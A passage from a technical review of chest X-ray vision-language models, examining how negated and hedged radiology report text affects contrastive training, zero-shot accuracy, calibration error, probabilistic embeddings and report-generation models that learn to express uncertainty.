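| BioViL-T (also uses earlier images) | 64.3% | 65.1% |
| CXR-CLIP | 78.3% | 73.6% |
| Ko and Park's standard CLIP | 75.4% | 72.4% |
| The same, with negated reports in training | 97.3% | 71.7% |
| With negated reports, soft targets and graphs | 96.5% | 80.1% |

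Ko and Park suspect that accuracy jumped to 97.3% because the model learned a shortcut. They made the negated reports for training by the same process as those for the test, so the model may simply have learned to avoid reports with an out-of-place denial. Accuracy on shortened reports, which contain no added denial, fell slightly. The results for individual findings also suggest a shortcut. The model did best when the added sentence denied a fracture or a medical device, and below average when it denied pneumonia, pneumothorax or effusion. Ko and Park think this is because radiologists deny fractures and devices less often. A false "no pneumothorax" is hard to spot because thousands of real reports contain the same phrase.

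That also explains why negated reports can do harm: they add false mismatches, since "no pneumothorax" is true of most other images in the batch. Ko and Park's soft targets address this by giving credit to reports with similar findings. A labeler turns each report into a list of findings that are present, and the program computes the cosine similarity *S* between two lists. The unscaled target is

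$$y = \frac{S-0.8}{1-0.8}$$

for similarities above 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Suppose one report has four findings and another has the same four plus a fifth. Their similarity is 0.894, so *y* is 0.47. The image's own report gets 1, and after scaling, the two targets are 0.68 and 0.32.

They used labels because similarity between texts can be misleading. "There is no pneumothorax or pleural effusion" and "Right small pneumothorax. Left pleural effusion" contradict each other, but their text similarity was 0.875. Their similarity by labels was 0.

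On a separate pneumonia test, zero-shot AUC was 0.812 for standard CLIP, 0.820 with negated reports alone, 0.844 with soft targets from texts and labels, and 0.864 with both. Negated reports therefore helped more when combined with soft targets, raising AUC by 0.020 rather than 0.008.

Another test by Ko and Park suggests that some models detect abnormality in general more than particular findings. It covered 1,915 findings that were present and 1,915 that were absent, using prompts of the form "There is" and "There is no". BioViL classified 80% of the present findings and 67% of the absent ones as present. GLoRIA's figures were 87% and 89%. The full version of Ko and Park's model classified only 10% of the absent findings as present, but it also did so for only 38% of the present ones.

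Ko and Park's labels have no category for a hedged finding, but their graphs come from a program that marks each observation in a report as present, absent or uncertain. That mark becomes part of the graph's embedding, which makes it one of the few training signals in the field that distinguish a hedge from a denial. But CXR-Align has no hedged versions of its reports, so it can't measure whether the text encoder learned the difference.

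### Similarity and inference tests

BioViL's text encoder looks much better on single sentences. Boecking and colleagues tested it on RadNLI, where the model has to decide whether one sentence from a MIMIC-CXR report follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. After training on a related set of clinical sentences, it was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% for a general biomedical encoder. It had scored 60.5% before the joint training with images, so learning to match text to X-rays did not make it worse at this task.

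They also compared embeddings directly. Pairs in which one sentence implied the other had an average cosine similarity of 0.884, while contradictory pairs averaged 0.798 lower, or about 0.09. This wide gap is compatible with BioViL's weak 60.5% on CXR-Align, where one changed sentence has to stand out from an entire report. However, neither RadNLI result includes a separate score for hedged sentences, and "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" don't contradict each other anyway.

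*RadBERT-CL* (Jaiswal, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reports the similarity between a hedged sentence, "subtle opacity at the right base could represent infection", and a more definite one, "patchy left base opacity represent severe infection". Two standard text encoders gave similarities of 0.91 and 0.90, and the paper's own encoder gave 0.43. The sentences also differ in side and severity, so the drop can't be attributed to "could". This is only one pair, and the encoders were trained without images. The standard encoders gave at least 0.89 to every pair in the comparison, including a direct contradiction, so a high value from them doesn't mean much.

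Another problem is that Jaiswal and colleagues trained their encoder to treat uncertainty and negation alike. A program used the same flag for sentences containing a negation and sentences containing an expression of uncertainty. Training pulled together sentences about the same disease with the same flag, so "possible pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" counted as a match. The project behind RadNLI also grouped the two. *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (2020) describes its rules for making extra training pairs automatically, which count a sentence with an uncertain finding as negated. The experts' test pairs don't depend on those rules. CorLIP also counts uncertain findings as absent in its X-ray experiments.

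Text encoders can learn the distinction when they are trained on labels that mark it. Jaiswal and colleagues fine-tuned their text encoder to classify mentions of findings as positive, negative or uncertain, and tested it on 687 reports that radiologists had labeled. For uncertain mentions, F1 was 0.81 for pneumonia and 0.88 for consolidation, but only 0.43 for an enlarged heart.

### Prompts that are themselves hedged

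Some standard prompts for pneumonia are hedged. BioViL's positive prompt, which Ko and Park also use, is "Findings suggesting pneumonia". *Unlocking the Power of Spatial and Temporal Information in Medical Multimodal Pre-training* (2024) uses four positive prompts from BioViL-T, including "This opacity can represent pneumonia". Hedged prompts make sense because they resemble the training text more closely, but they also make the "positive" class in these tests partly a class of doubtful cases.

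Boecking and colleagues tried several wordings on BioViL and on a baseline that used an older text encoder, ClinicalBERT. These are the zero-shot AUCs for pneumonia:

| Positive prompt | Negative prompt | BioViL | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Findings suggesting pneumonia" | "No evidence of pneumonia" | 0.831 | 0.815 |
| "Findings consistent with pneumonia" | "No evidence of pneumonia" | 0.838 | 0.782 |
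| "Findings suggesting pneumonia" | "There is no evidence of acute pneumonia" | 0.822 | 0.731 |
| "Consistent with the diagnosis of pneumonia" | "There is no evidence of acute pneumonia" | 0.839 | 0.694 |

Radiologists in the surveys treated "consistent with" as stronger than "suggestive of". Using the stronger phrase raised BioViL's AUC by 0.007 and 0.017 but lowered the baseline's by 0.033 and 0.037. Rewording the denial changed the baseline's AUC more, by 0.084 when the other prompt was "Findings suggesting pneumonia".

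BioViL's differences may be small because the encoder represents the two phrases almost identically, or because it represents them differently but still ranks the patients in nearly the same order, as an ideal model might if both phrases fit pneumonia better than healthy lungs. AUC can't distinguish these explanations, but the similarity between the two prompts would help, as would the scores of X-rays that radiologists found doubtful. Boecking and colleagues also didn't test "possible pneumonia" or "pneumonia cannot be excluded", where the difference should be larger.

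### Training with and without hedges

The most direct evidence would come from training the same contrastive model several times on the same X-rays, with the hedging phrases in the reports kept, removed or rewritten. No published study appears to have done this, so it is unknown how much of the damage comes from hedged text.

The closest comparison, in Jaiswal and colleagues' paper, involves only text. One version of their contrastive training discarded every sentence with a negation or an expression of uncertainty, and another kept those sentences and used the flag. After fine-tuning on labels, the average F1 was 0.801 without the sentences and 0.804 with them. For pneumonia, it was 0.846 and 0.847. These similar scores are weak evidence that hedges are harmless, because fine-tuning on labels for most of MIMIC-CXR could have taught both versions whatever they had missed. The experiment also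 removed negations, so it did not test hedges alone.

Ko and Park also rewrote their training reports, but for a different reason. They used a language model to remove comparisons with earlier images, such as "stable" and "new". They note that even their standard CLIP then matched or beat most published models after fine-tuning. They credit the rewriting, though they didn't train on the original reports for comparison. The same procedure could delete hedging phrases just as easily.

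### From negation to hedging

An encoder that fails on "no" will probably fail on "possible" too, for three reasons. Both are short modifiers that leave the noun unchanged, so an encoder that responds mainly to nouns will miss both. Learning the hedge also reduces the loss less than learning the negation does, if the calculation above is roughly right. Finally, hedges take dozens of forms, while a few stock forms cover most denials, so there are fewer examples of each hedge, and they are used inconsistently.

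This isn't proof, because hedges differ from denials in ways that could help a model. If radiologists mostly hedge about hazy patches, as writer B did in the worked example, the reward for learning the phrase could be well above 0.18. "No pneumonia", by contrast, has no typical appearance, since it fits clear lungs, broken ribs and enlarged hearts. Hedged sentences also tend to contain distinctive nouns, such as "opacity" or "atelectasis", so a bag-of-words model might recognize many of them without using the hedging phrase.

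An encoder that ignores words like "possible" would treat hedged mentions as definite ones, much as the U-Ones policy counts uncertain CheXpert labels as positive. "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" could produce the opposite error. An encoder that has learned to treat words like "no" and "cannot" as signs of absence, regardless of what they negate, may place the phrase near "no pneumonia". The CheXpert labeler has a special rule to prevent this mistake.

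## Why the confidence of chest X-ray models is unreliable

In the few published measurements of chest X-ray models, the expected calibration error (ECE) mostly lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Hedged text is one possible cause, since a model whose text encoder treats "possible pneumonia" like "pneumonia" should give wrong probabilities. But it is not the most likely cause of the most striking results. Evaluators often convert similarities into probabilities in a way that would make even a perfect model's probabilities wrong.

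### Published measurements

Sourget and colleagues drew calibration curves for six contrastive models (MedCLIP, BioViL, BioViL-T, MedImageInsight, CheXzero and CXR-CLIP) detecting pneumothorax in X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. All six were miscalibrated, MedImageInsight the least. CheXzero, MedCLIP and CXR-CLIP gave nearly every patient a probability close to 50%. Of these three, only CXR-CLIP ranked patients barely better than guessing, with a mean AUC of 0.54 over six findings on MIMIC-CXR.

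The study doesn't report ECE values, but they are easy to estimate for those three models. About 10% of the 25,596 test X-rays were labeled as showing a pneumothorax, so a model that assigns every X-ray a 50% probability of pneumothorax has an ECE of about 0.40.

*Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (Basu, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) measured expected calibration error (ECE) for two models on two chest X-ray collections, one for detecting COVID-19 and the other, RSNA, for detecting pneumonia. Confidence here means the probability the model gives to the answer it picks.

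| Model | Test data | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMedCLIP | COVID-19 | 84% | 95% | 0.11 |
| BioMedCLIP | RSNA | 50% | 79% | 0.29 |
| MedCLIP | COVID-19 | 79% | 50% | 0.29 |
| MedCLIP | RSNA | 48% | 34% | 0.14 |

BioMedCLIP was overconfident and MedCLIP underconfident. A model's top answer must have a probability of at least 50% when there are two choices and at least 33% when there are three. MedCLIP's average confidence levels of 50% and 34% therefore look like the minimums for a two-answer and a three-answer test. If so, its expected calibration error (ECE) is its accuracy minus that minimum, which would explain why MedCLIP looks worse calibrated on the collection where it is more often right.

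Sourget and colleagues call MedCLIP overconfident, which seems to contradict this only because the two groups measure different things. Suppose a model gives a healthy patient a 49% probability of pneumothorax. That is far too high as a probability of disease, but the prediction is still "no pneumothorax", and 51% confidence in that prediction is far too low.

*MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,638 calibration experiments on medical images, but only 138 of them used chest X-rays, with the same two models and two collections. Its zero-shot figures are identical to those of Basu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the benchmark's, so the two sets count as one measurement. The benchmark also tests prompt tuning, which replaces most of a prompt's words with numbers learned from labeled images, here 16 per class. On RSNA, tuning raised BioMedCLIP's accuracy from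 50% to 64% and cut its ECE from 0.29 to 0.09. MedCLIP's accuracy rose from 48% to 52%, but its confidence didn't change, so its ECE rose from 0.14 to 0.19.

The ranking of calibration methods on one dataset also did not predict their ranking on another. Sharifdeen and colleagues compared these rankings for 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average rank correlation was −0.06, and none of the 30 correlations was significantly positive.

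In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) froze MedCLIP's image encoder and trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on its output. They did not use the text encoder. The final probes ranked patients well, with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.88 for pneumothorax in two collections and 0.91 for an enlarged heart, but all of them were overconfident.

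Pedersen and colleagues don't report ECE either, but we can calculate a minimum from their other figures. For an enlarged heart, the probabilities were on average only 0.23 to 0.28 away from 0.5. The average probability was therefore at least 0.22, while 8.6% of the test X-rays showed the finding, so the ECE was at least 0.13. Prompts can't have caused this error, since the probes don't use any. But the error may be weak evidence about MedCLIP, because the probes may have needed more training. About 9% of the training X-rays showed an enlarged heart, and a fully trained probe would at least have learned that average.

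The original CLIP is much better calibrated on ordinary photographs. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average zero-shot ECE of 0.04 over 11 collections, and *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) reports 0.05 over four harder ones. So contrastive training alone doesn't make a model badly calibrated. But calibration can become as poor as the medical models' without radiology reports. In the second paper, one method of adapting CLIP to each test photograph raised its accuracy from 57% to 63% and its ECE from 0.05 to 0.28. Radiology's hedged text therefore may not explain why the medical models are worse calibrated than CLIP.

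Small differences in expected calibration error (ECE) deserve little weight. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) reports that calibration error changed by up to 0.23 when some of its estimators of model reliability were rerun under a newer version of a statistics library.

### The missing multiplier

*Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) explains that getting probabilities from CLIP involves multiplying each cosine similarity by about 100 before the softmax, which is the same as using a temperature of 0.01. If an image has similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 with the two prompts, the first prompt gets a probability of 99% with this factor and 51% without it.

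Some radiology researchers leave out the scaling factor. The formula in *Visual Prompt Engineering for Vision Language Models in Radiology* (2024) applies the softmax to the raw similarities, and Sourget and colleagues describe the same step without mentioning a factor. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022), which also tests CLIP models on X-rays, avoids treating cosine similarities as probabilities and reports only AUC.

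Raw similarities can't give well-calibrated probabilities for a rare finding. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so two of them differ by at most 2, and the softmax can only produce probabilities between 12% and 88%. About 10% of the X-rays in Sourget and colleagues' test were positive, so even a perfect model scored this way would have given an average patient too high a probability.

The missing factor could also explain why only three of the six models clustered around 50%. A model trained with a low temperature can match images to texts using tiny differences in similarity, which nearly disappear in a softmax without that factor. BioViL, whose fixed temperature of 0.5 forces it to spread its similarities out, isn't among the three. This explanation is an inference, but anyone with the models could quickly test it by restoring each model's own factor.

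*MVC-Bench* tested temperature scaling, which fits the factor to labeled cases, and this should have settled the matter for MedCLIP. The fitted factor should have raised MedCLIP's confidence on the COVID-19 images toward its accuracy of 79%. According to the paper's tables, however, its confidence was still 50% after scaling, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.29. The same column lists 0.01 as the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group of predictions. Since ECE is the average of these gaps, it can't exceed the largest one, so there must be an error in the experiment or the table.

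The benchmark's own method seems to lower MedCLIP's ECE on these images from 0.29 to 0.24. But ECE computed with equal-sized groups is 0.29 both before and after, so that improvement is doubtful too.

### How much hedged text could add

Suppose a hospital X-rays 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia. There are 800 clear X-rays with a 2% chance of pneumonia, 150 hazy ones with a 30% chance and 50 dense ones with a 78% chance. An ideal contrastive model scores each X-ray against the prompts "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia".

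In the rows marked "hedged", the text encoder ignored hedging phrases in training, so only half of the X-rays it associates with "pneumonia" show the disease, which is roughly the share implied by the counts in Lunguage++. Two other assumptions are that the other half look like typical healthy X-rays and that denials are always right. The ECE is calculated with each kind of X-ray as one group.

| Training text | Base rate | Factor | Clear (2%) | Hazy (30%) | Dense (78%) | ECE |
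|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhedged | Included | Included | 2% | 30% | 78% | 0 |
| Hedged | Included | Included | 6% | 21% | 65% | 0.05 |
| Unhedged | Missing | Included | 16% | 79% | 97% | 0.19 |
| Hedged | Missing | Included | 37% | 71% | 94% | 0.35 |
| Unhedged | Missing | Missing | 50% | 50% | 51% | 0.42 |
| Hedged | Missing | Missing | 50% | 50% | 51% | 0.43 |

Hedged text alone does modest harm. It does much more harm when the two-prompt comparison also omits the base rate, as the usual formula does, because the doubtful cases then pull the predictions for the large group of clear X-rays toward 50%. If the factor is missing too, hedging makes almost no difference, since every patient gets about 50% anyway. The ranking is the same in all six rows, so these differences would not show up in the AUC.

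The published measurements also come mostly from cases where hedging should matter little. Sourget and colleagues' curves are for pneumothorax, which radiologists hedge about far less than pneumonia. BioMedCLIP, the overconfident model, learned from 15 million image–text pairs in the scientific literature, so hedging in hospital reports can't explain much of its error. A curve for pneumonia from a model trained on reports, with the factor restored, would be more informative, but none of these studies includes one.

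### Prompts, drains and test labels

Prompt wording can change probabilities a lot. When similarities are multiplied by 100, a new wording that raises the difference between two of them by 0.01 turns a probability of 50% into 73%. Sourget and colleagues compared "Chest Pneumothorax" with "Chest No Findings", which isn't its opposite. A patient with pneumonia but no pneumothorax fits neither prompt and may well get too high a probability of pneumothorax.

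With prompts of this form, BioViL's AUC for pneumonia was 0.49, compared with 0.83 with Boecking and colleagues' own prompts. The test images were different, so the prompts may account for only part of the gap. Sharifdeen and colleagues tested how wording affects calibration, but only on photographs of the retina. Of seven wordings, "a photo of a" gave the most stable expected calibration error across datasets, while the error with "The DR level is" (DR stands for diabetic retinopathy) was unstable.

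Shortcuts may also make a model's confidence unreliable. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so a model can do well by looking for drains. Five of Sourget and colleagues' six models did better on X-rays with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted measure of precision and recall. A model that relies on drains will give too high a probability to patients with a drain whose lung has already re-expanded, and too low a probability to untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. These errors can cancel out in an overall calibration curve.

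The size of the effect is uncertain, because the drain labels for X-rays without a pneumothorax came from a neural network. It labeled 46% of them as having drains, which seems far too many. It also missed some drains. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images themselves, and three labeled "no drain" had one. In their own test of MedCLIP, the AUC was 0.84 with drains and 0.81 without.

The test labels may be the most awkward problem, because they can make a good model look bad. In Lunguage++, 214 of the 439 mentions of pneumonia are hedged, with an average probability of 0.42. A perfect model would give each hedged case its true probability and get all the definite cases right. Its ECE would still be 0.20 if the evaluator counted hedged cases as negative, and 0.28 if the evaluator counted them as positive. These errors come entirely from the labels, and they are as large as most of the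 published ones.

Report-based labels can also hide a model's error if the model learned the same bias from the reports. The labels for the pneumothorax curves came from reports, but too few of the hedges are about pneumothorax to have distorted those labels much. The RSNA collection has boxes that mark suspected pneumonia on the images, so its labels don't depend on a report's wording in the same way.

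### Separating the causes

A hospital with labeled cases can correct both the factor and the base rate by fitting two numbers, *a* and *b*, for each finding:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,(s_1 - s_0) + b$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the image's similarities to the positive and negative prompts. Temperature scaling fits only *a*, so a patient with equal similarities still gets a predicted probability of 50%, however rare the disease is.

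In the worked example, this correction also removes most of the calibration error caused by hedging. It cuts the ECE from 0.35 to 0.02 for the model with hedged text and no base rate. This helps the hospital, but the hospital can't tell from a successful correction what was wrong with the model.

The fitted numbers are more informative. In the example, *a* is 1 for the model trained on unhedged text and about 1.65 for the one trained on hedged text, because the diluted prompt gives scores that are too close together. A model uses the same temperature for every finding. So if pneumonia needed a much larger *a* than an enlarged heart, which radiologists rarely hedge about in MIMIC-CXR, the temperature couldn't explain the difference. A badly chosen prompt could still explain it, so the comparison would need several wordings for each finding. The test needs only an existing model and labels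 that don't come from reports.

A firmer answer requires training the same model on reports with the hedges kept, removed or rewritten, an experiment that is still missing. Removing the hedges would have to mean dropping whole sentences, because deleting only the word "possible" turns a doubtful report into a definite one. Researchers would then fit *a* and *b* for each version and test each against CT scans or fresh readings of the images, for images with and without drains.

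None of the calibration studies above varied the hedging in the training text. The abdominal CT experiment in *GreenRFM* came closest, but it varied only the labels, and every version of the model trained on the same hedged reports.

### Embeddings with a spread

Another approach is to change the embeddings so that they can represent uncertainty. A probabilistic model represents each image and each text as a Gaussian distribution, with a mean μ and a variance σ² in every dimension, rather than as the usual single point. A large variance is supposed to mark an ambiguous input.

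Elallaf, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedProbCLIP*, built such a model for chest X-rays. It uses the distance from PCME++, a general image–text model that Chun published in 2024:

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left[\frac{(\mu_{v,k}-\mu_{t,k})^2}{\sigma_{v,k}^2+\sigma_{t,k}^2} + \log\left(\sigma_{v,k}^2+\sigma_{t,k}^2\right)\right]$$

The subscripts *v* and *t* stand for the image and the text, and *k* runs over the dimensions. The first term makes a gap between the means matter less when the variances are large. The second term charges for large variances, so that the model can't simply make everything vague. Here is the distance in one dimension:

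| | Total variance 0.04 | Total variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Means 0.2 apart | −1.11 | 0.02 |
| Means 1 apart | 10.89 | 0.50 |

A narrow distribution gives a lower distance than a wide one if the means are close, but a very high distance if they are far apart. For a given gap between the means, the distance is lowest when the total variance equals the square of the gap.

The model turns the distance into a probability that the image and text belong together:

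$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,ad-b}}$$

The model learns *a* and *b*, and trains with an ordinary classifier's cross-entropy loss, where the target is 1 for a true pair and 0 for any other. (In the published loss, the term for mismatched pairs has a sign that would pull them together, presumably a misprint.) A further penalty keeps each distribution close to a standard one with mean 0 and variance 1.

### Variance as doubt or as breadth

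This loss has no term for a radiologist's doubt. A text's variance depends on the images paired with it, and a definite statement can be paired with very different images. Suppose four X-rays with "no pneumothorax" have means of −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 in some dimension, and three with "possible pneumonia" have means of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. If each text sits at the average of its images, the total variance that best fits the true pairs is 0.63 for the first and 0.007 for the second. The mismatched pairs and the penalty would change these values, but there is no reason to expect them to reverse the order. "No pneumothorax" therefore gets the larger variance, even though the radiologist was sure of it and unsure about "possible pneumonia".

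A hedging phrase could still get a large variance if radiologists used it inconsistently, since it would then accompany many kinds of X-ray. That would be useful to know, but the variance measures how scattered a phrase's images are rather than how uncertain the radiologist was. "Cannot exclude pneumonia" and "no fracture" could have the same variance for different reasons.

Elallaf and colleagues write that their model increases the variance for X-rays with subtle findings. They don't report any comparison of the variances with hedging phrases, uncertain labels or disagreement among radiologists. What they tested first was retrieval on MIMIC-CXR, where a model has to find the report that belongs to an X-ray. They retrained three other models for comparison, and the four results fit into a small table. Each number is the share of X-rays for which the right report came first:

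| | One image and one text per example | Two images and two texts per example |
|---|---|---|
| Points | CLIP: 14.3% | CXR-CLIP: 17.1% |
| Distributions | PCME++: 12.5% | MedProbCLIP: 21.0% |

Distribution embeddings did slightly worse than point embeddings with one image and one text, but better with two of each. MedProbCLIP also uses different losses from CXR-CLIP, so the distributions may not account for all of that improvement.

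MedProbCLIP had the highest mean accuracy on zero-shot classification over 13 categories, at 71%, compared with 66% for CXR-CLIP. If the variance helped the model handle doubtful reports, the gain should be largest for the findings that radiologists hedge about most. Radiologists often hedge about both pneumonia and consolidation, but accuracy was only slightly higher than plain CLIP's for pneumonia (73%, up from 72%) and much higher for consolidation (73%, up from 48%). It was also much higher for pleural effusion (87%, up from 69%), which radiologists hedge about less.

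The evidence for better "calibration" comes from a different test, in which the model skips the X-rays it is least confident about and errors are tracked as it answers more of them. MedProbCLIP had the lowest or second-lowest error on this test at every setting. This is useful because a hospital could send the skipped cases to a radiologist. But, like AUC, the test depends only on the order of the confidences, not on their calibration. Elallaf and colleagues report no ECE and don't specify whether the confidence in this test comes from the variance or from the match itself.

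*Distribution-Based Masked Medical Vision-Language Model Using Structured Reports* (Gowda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each word and image patch its own distribution. The model hides some words and patches and learns to predict their distributions from the rest. Its zero-shot AUC was 0.90 for pneumonia on RSNA and averaged 0.80 over 14 findings in the National Institutes of Health collection.

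Much of that performance seems to come from the text. Before training, Gowda and colleagues used a language model to turn each report into a list of observations and verdicts, and to add a definition of the disease and a description of how it looks on an X-ray. Training on the original reports gave an average AUC of 0.70 over the 14 findings, compared with 0.80 for the rewritten ones. The rewriting was partly meant to reduce variation in how radiologists describe things. If it also turned "possible pneumonia" into a verdict of pneumonia, the model designed to capture ambiguity would have trained on text with much of the ambiguity removed. The paper contains no check of this, and no test of the variances or of calibration.

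Someone with a trained copy of MedProbCLIP could easily test what its learned variance means by entering "pneumonia", "possible pneumonia", "no pneumonia" and "no pneumothorax" and comparing the four variances. "Possible pneumonia" should have the largest variance if variance reflects doubt, but the two denials should have the largest if it reflects how many X-rays a text fits. The same person could then run the 2,066 hedged mentions in Lunguage++ through the text encoder and check whether the variance is highest for mentions with a probability near 50%, comparing only texts that fit about the same number of images.

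## Report-writing models that learn to hedge

A contrastive model only has to match the phrase "possible pneumonia" to an image, but a report-writing model has to choose when to use it. It can learn to hedge as often as radiologists do, and about the same findings, without learning to hedge when its own statements are likely to be wrong.

Ordinary training only teaches the model to imitate radiologists by predicting each word of their reports. This works when the image itself is ambiguous. If a hazy patch could be pneumonia or collapsed lung, radiologists hedge, and a model that copies them does too.

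Learning to hedge by imitating radiologists' reports fails when radiologists can detect findings that the model can't. Suppose a model can't distinguish between 100 X-rays, 30 of which show a small pneumothorax. The radiologists identified all 30, so 30 reports say "small pneumothorax" and 70 say "no pneumothorax". A model that imitated them perfectly would write "small pneumothorax" for a random 30% of the X-rays and "no pneumothorax" for the rest. It would be right 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) and would never hedge, because the radiologists never did.

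### How CURV and UR2-MLLM learn hedges

*CURV* (2025) presents a method for teaching a small vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, to express doubt in X-ray reports. Training has three stages:

1. The model learns to find doubtful regions from 112,111 samples, each of which links a box on an X-ray to a body region and a hedged phrase.
2. It learns to write findings, reasoning and an impression from 2,000 reports, for which a language model wrote the reasoning.
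3. It writes reports of its own, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score covers format, accuracy and coherence, and *CURV* also lists an evaluation of uncertainty expressions among its parts.

One sample from the first stage links a box in the left lower lung to the phrase "Bilateral nodular opacities that most likely represent nipple shadows". The sample marks the left lower lung as uncertain, even though the radiologist was fairly sure the spots were harmless and saw them on both sides of the chest.

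*UR2-MLLM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three stages, but a hedge about a region in the model's reasoning is supposed to make the model look at that region again before it finishes the report.

A simple filter first removes about 60% of sentences as clearly free of doubt, and a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, checks the rest for hedges. The boxes come from Chest ImaGenome, a dataset that links phrases in MIMIC-CXR reports to anatomical regions. This yields 542,834 "uncertain" boxes on 101,457 images.

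That is more doubt than a count of hedging terms would suggest. Chen and colleagues found only 155,542 uses of 35 such terms in all of MIMIC-CXR, or about one for every 3.5 boxes. One hedge can cover several boxes, but Qwen may also have flagged phrases that express no doubt. Its instructions list "appears" and "consistent with" as signs of uncertainty. However, "the heart appears normal" may just describe the image, and respondents to Shinagare and colleagues' survey most often chose "consistent with" to express complete confidence.

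The second stage uses reasoning texts from CURV. When a sentence matches one of the boxed phrases, Qwen rewrites it to include one of twelve hedges. The program then inserts a command to look at the region again, followed by a short summary of the second look. The resulting data contains 3,172 second looks on 1,292 images, plus another 617 images whose reasoning includes no second look.

In the third stage, the model writes four versions of each report, and training favors the versions with the higher scores. Besides format, accuracy and coherence, the score includes a reward for looking in the right place:

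$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n}\left[s(b_e,t_e)-\bar s(b_e,t_e)\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of second looks, and $s(b_e,t_e)$ is BioMedCLIP's similarity score between the boxed part of the image and the summary sentence. The program subtracts $\bar s$, the average similarity for random boxes of the same size. If the chosen box scores 0.35 and the random ones average 0.30, that look earns 0.05. This reward doesn't depend on whether the hedge was justified, and BioMedCLIP, as a contrastive model, may hardly respond to the hedging phrase.

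### Hedges that no radiologist wrote

The rewriting should affect only statements that a radiologist hedged, but it probably adds hedges elsewhere too. The sentences come from a language model's reasoning, not from reports, and each rewritten one must contain a hedge. If Qwen fails to supply one in two attempts, a rule inserts "may" or "which may". The summary of the second look must also contain a hedge, even when Qwen is instructed to confirm the finding, so the model never trains on a second look that resolves the uncertainty.

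In an example that Chen and colleagues present as a success, the radiologist had written "Mild cardiomegaly is similar to prior", without a hedge. The model's reasoning mentions "mild cardiomegaly, which may indicate an enlarged heart", although cardiomegaly means an enlarged heart. It then describes a small mass that "appears to be consistent with a tumor", which isn't in the radiologist's report. After the second look, the reasoning describes the left lung as not consistent with a tumor, then raises concern about lung cancer in the next sentence. The final report omits the mass and closely matches the radiologist's.

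The appendix compares the model's hedging vocabulary with that of radiologists on 200 test reports. The radiologists' most common hedge was "likely", at 2.69 uses per thousand words, but every version of the model used "appears" most. Radiologists used "appears" 2.03 times per thousand words, compared with 4.34 for the model after the second stage and 8.11 after the third. For "suggestive of", the rates were 0.49, 2.17 and 4.74. Without the reward for looking in the right place, both increases were smaller, but the model used "could", "possibly" and "might" more often than radiologists did.

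Chen and colleagues trace the overuse to the second stage and note that reinforcement learning amplified it. The rewriting instructions are a likely source, since they give "appears enlarged" as a good example and require "suggestive of" in place of "suggestive". Some of the increase may also come from the comparison, because the rewriting put the hedges in the model's reasoning, and radiologists' reports have no reasoning section. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether the model's counts include that reasoning. Still, the model fails even the easier test of hedging like a radiologist.

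There is only weak evidence that the model hedges where it should. By the paper's standard, 35.0% of the test X-rays needed a second look. After the second stage, the model took a second look at 25.5% of X-rays and caught 25.6% of those that needed one, about what it would catch by choosing at random. After the third stage, the figures were 51.6% and 64.3%, so about 44% of its second looks were warranted. An appendix table gives 74.5% instead of 51.6%. If that is correct and the other figures stand, only about 30% of the second looks were warranted, less than the 35% expected by chance.

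The paper twice mentions a calibration analysis for each finding but doesn't include one. It does report scores from GPT-4o, which rated 50 reasoning texts per model from 1 to 5. The average score for hedge placement rose from 2.38 after the second stage to 2.56 after the third, a difference that could easily be chance. A score of 3 meant that some hedges were warranted and others misplaced. GPT-4o had the radiologist's report but not the X-ray, so it could judge hedges only against the report.

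The reports became more accurate, with an average F1 of 0.14 over 14 CheXpert categories, compared with 0.05 for CURV, though both scores are low. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hedging phrases are a coarse signal of doubt and suggest using radiologists' confidence ratings or calibrated probabilities instead. The probabilities that Rabaey and colleagues assigned to hedged mentions could be a start.

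### Rewarding honest probabilities

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, object that methods like CURV reproduce radiologists' expressions of confidence and ignore the model's own uncertainty. Their method, ConRad, trains a model to add a number from 0 to 10 to its report, or to each sentence, and rewards the number for matching how correct the text is. For a whole report, the reward is

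$$R = \lambda\left[\,s\log \hat p + (1-s)\log(1-\hat p)\,\right]$$

where $\hat p$ is the stated confidence divided by 10, *s* is a correctness score between 0 and 1, and λ is a scaling factor, set to 100. For single sentences, *s* is either 0 or 1, and the program averages the rewards. It keeps $\hat p$ slightly away from 0 and 1, where the logarithm could be infinite.

This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best expected reward comes from stating the true probability. If a sentence has a probability *q* of being right, the expected reward (leaving out λ) is *q* log $\hat p$ + (1 − *q*) log(1 − $\hat p$). Its slope is *q*/$\hat p$ − (1 − *q*)/(1 − $\hat p$), which is zero only when $\hat p$ equals *q*. Here are the expected rewards for a sentence with a 70% chance of being right:

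| Stated probability | Logarithmic reward | Brier reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | **−0.61** | **−0.21** | 0.58 |
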